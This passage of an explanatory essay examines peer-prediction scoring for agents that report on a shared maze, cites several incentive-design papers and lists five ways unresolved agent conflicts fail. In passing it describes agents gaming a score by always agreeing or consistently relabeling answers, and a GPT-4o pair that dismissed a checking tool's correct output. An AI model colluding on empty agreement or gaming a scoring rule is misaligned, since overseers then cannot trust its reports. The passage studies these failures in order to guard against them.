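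Comparing reports across several tasks removes the reward for agreeing regardless of what the agents observe. One score is how often two agents' reports match on the same cell minus how often they match on different cells. Honest agents in the example match on the same cell 82% of the time. They each report a wall 34% of the time, so their reports on different cells match 55% of the time (0.34² + 0.66²), and their score is 0.82 − 0.55 = 0.27. Agents that always say "path" match on every comparison, so they score 1 − 1 = 0.

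*Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) applies the same idea to hospitals that label medical images. It pays each hospital based on how much information its labels share with another hospital's, and this calculation requires at least two images. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) can't eliminate empty agreement either, but under its payment rule, every agent except the first receives nothing for it.

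Even these schemes can't distinguish honest reports from a consistent relabeling. If both agents call every wall a path and every path a wall, they match just as often and earn the same 0.27. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that for a large class of schemes, at least one such relabeling always scores at least as high as honesty.

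Agents may also coordinate on something easier to assess than the truth, such as an essay's length instead of its quality. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares peer prediction with spot checks by someone who knows the answer. It proves that adding any of several peer-prediction schemes to spot checks doesn't reduce the number of checks needed to make honest effort the agents' best outcome, and can increase that number. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) also mentions random checks against the truth as an alternative way to encourage effort.

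Peer prediction is a poor substitute for a check in the split maze. If agent 2 can't see a cell, its guess matches agent 1's report no more often than a report about some other cell would. An honest agent 1 then scores zero, the same as an agent that always says "path". The method is also aimed at the wrong problem when agents share a goal, because it rewards honesty but can't correct an honest misreading. After a single contradiction, both agents receive the same score, so the scores don't show which one is wrong.

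### Five ways to fail

A conflict that agents can't check can end badly in several ways, each with a different cause.

- *Deadlock.* Both agents have to approve an action, and neither has new evidence. A default can end the standoff without settling the facts, as when Lamport and colleagues' lieutenants retreat because they have received no valid order. A sensible default favors the cheaper mistake, such as taking a detour around a corridor that may be clear.
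- *Surrender by the agent that was right.* An agent gives its partner's claim more weight than the evidence justifies. In the model of biased reports by Shi and colleagues, an agent that should put the probability of a wall at 10% says 42% after its partner says 90%, if the pull toward the partner has a strength of 0.8. The correct observation then disappears from the conversation unless the agent also states what it saw.
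- *False agreement.* The agents treat agreement as the goal, or as proof. Examples are the GPT-4o pair that dismissed a checking tool's correct output, and agents that earn more by always saying "path". Agreement adds evidence only when the agents could have disagreed.
- *Exclusion of an honest agent.* A system mistakes an unusual observation for a dishonest one. This can be costly because a vehicle with a different view may be the only one that sees a hazard. In the TrustFlip study, leaving the targeted vehicle out of every frame lowered detection precision by 4.8 to 10.6 points, even in scenes without the deceptive object.
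- *A shared error that never produces a conflict.* Both agents have the same flaw, such as a common blind spot, and make the same mistake. No method that starts from a contradiction can catch it.

Shared errors also make the number of conflicts a misleading measure of quality. The table shows two agents that each misread 10% of the cells they both see, at different levels of correlation between their errors.

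| Correlation between errors | Cells on which they conflict | Cells on which both are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 10% |

Each agent's accuracy is the same in all three rows. As the agents' errors become more alike, their conflicts disappear and the mistakes that neither agent disputes increase tenfold.
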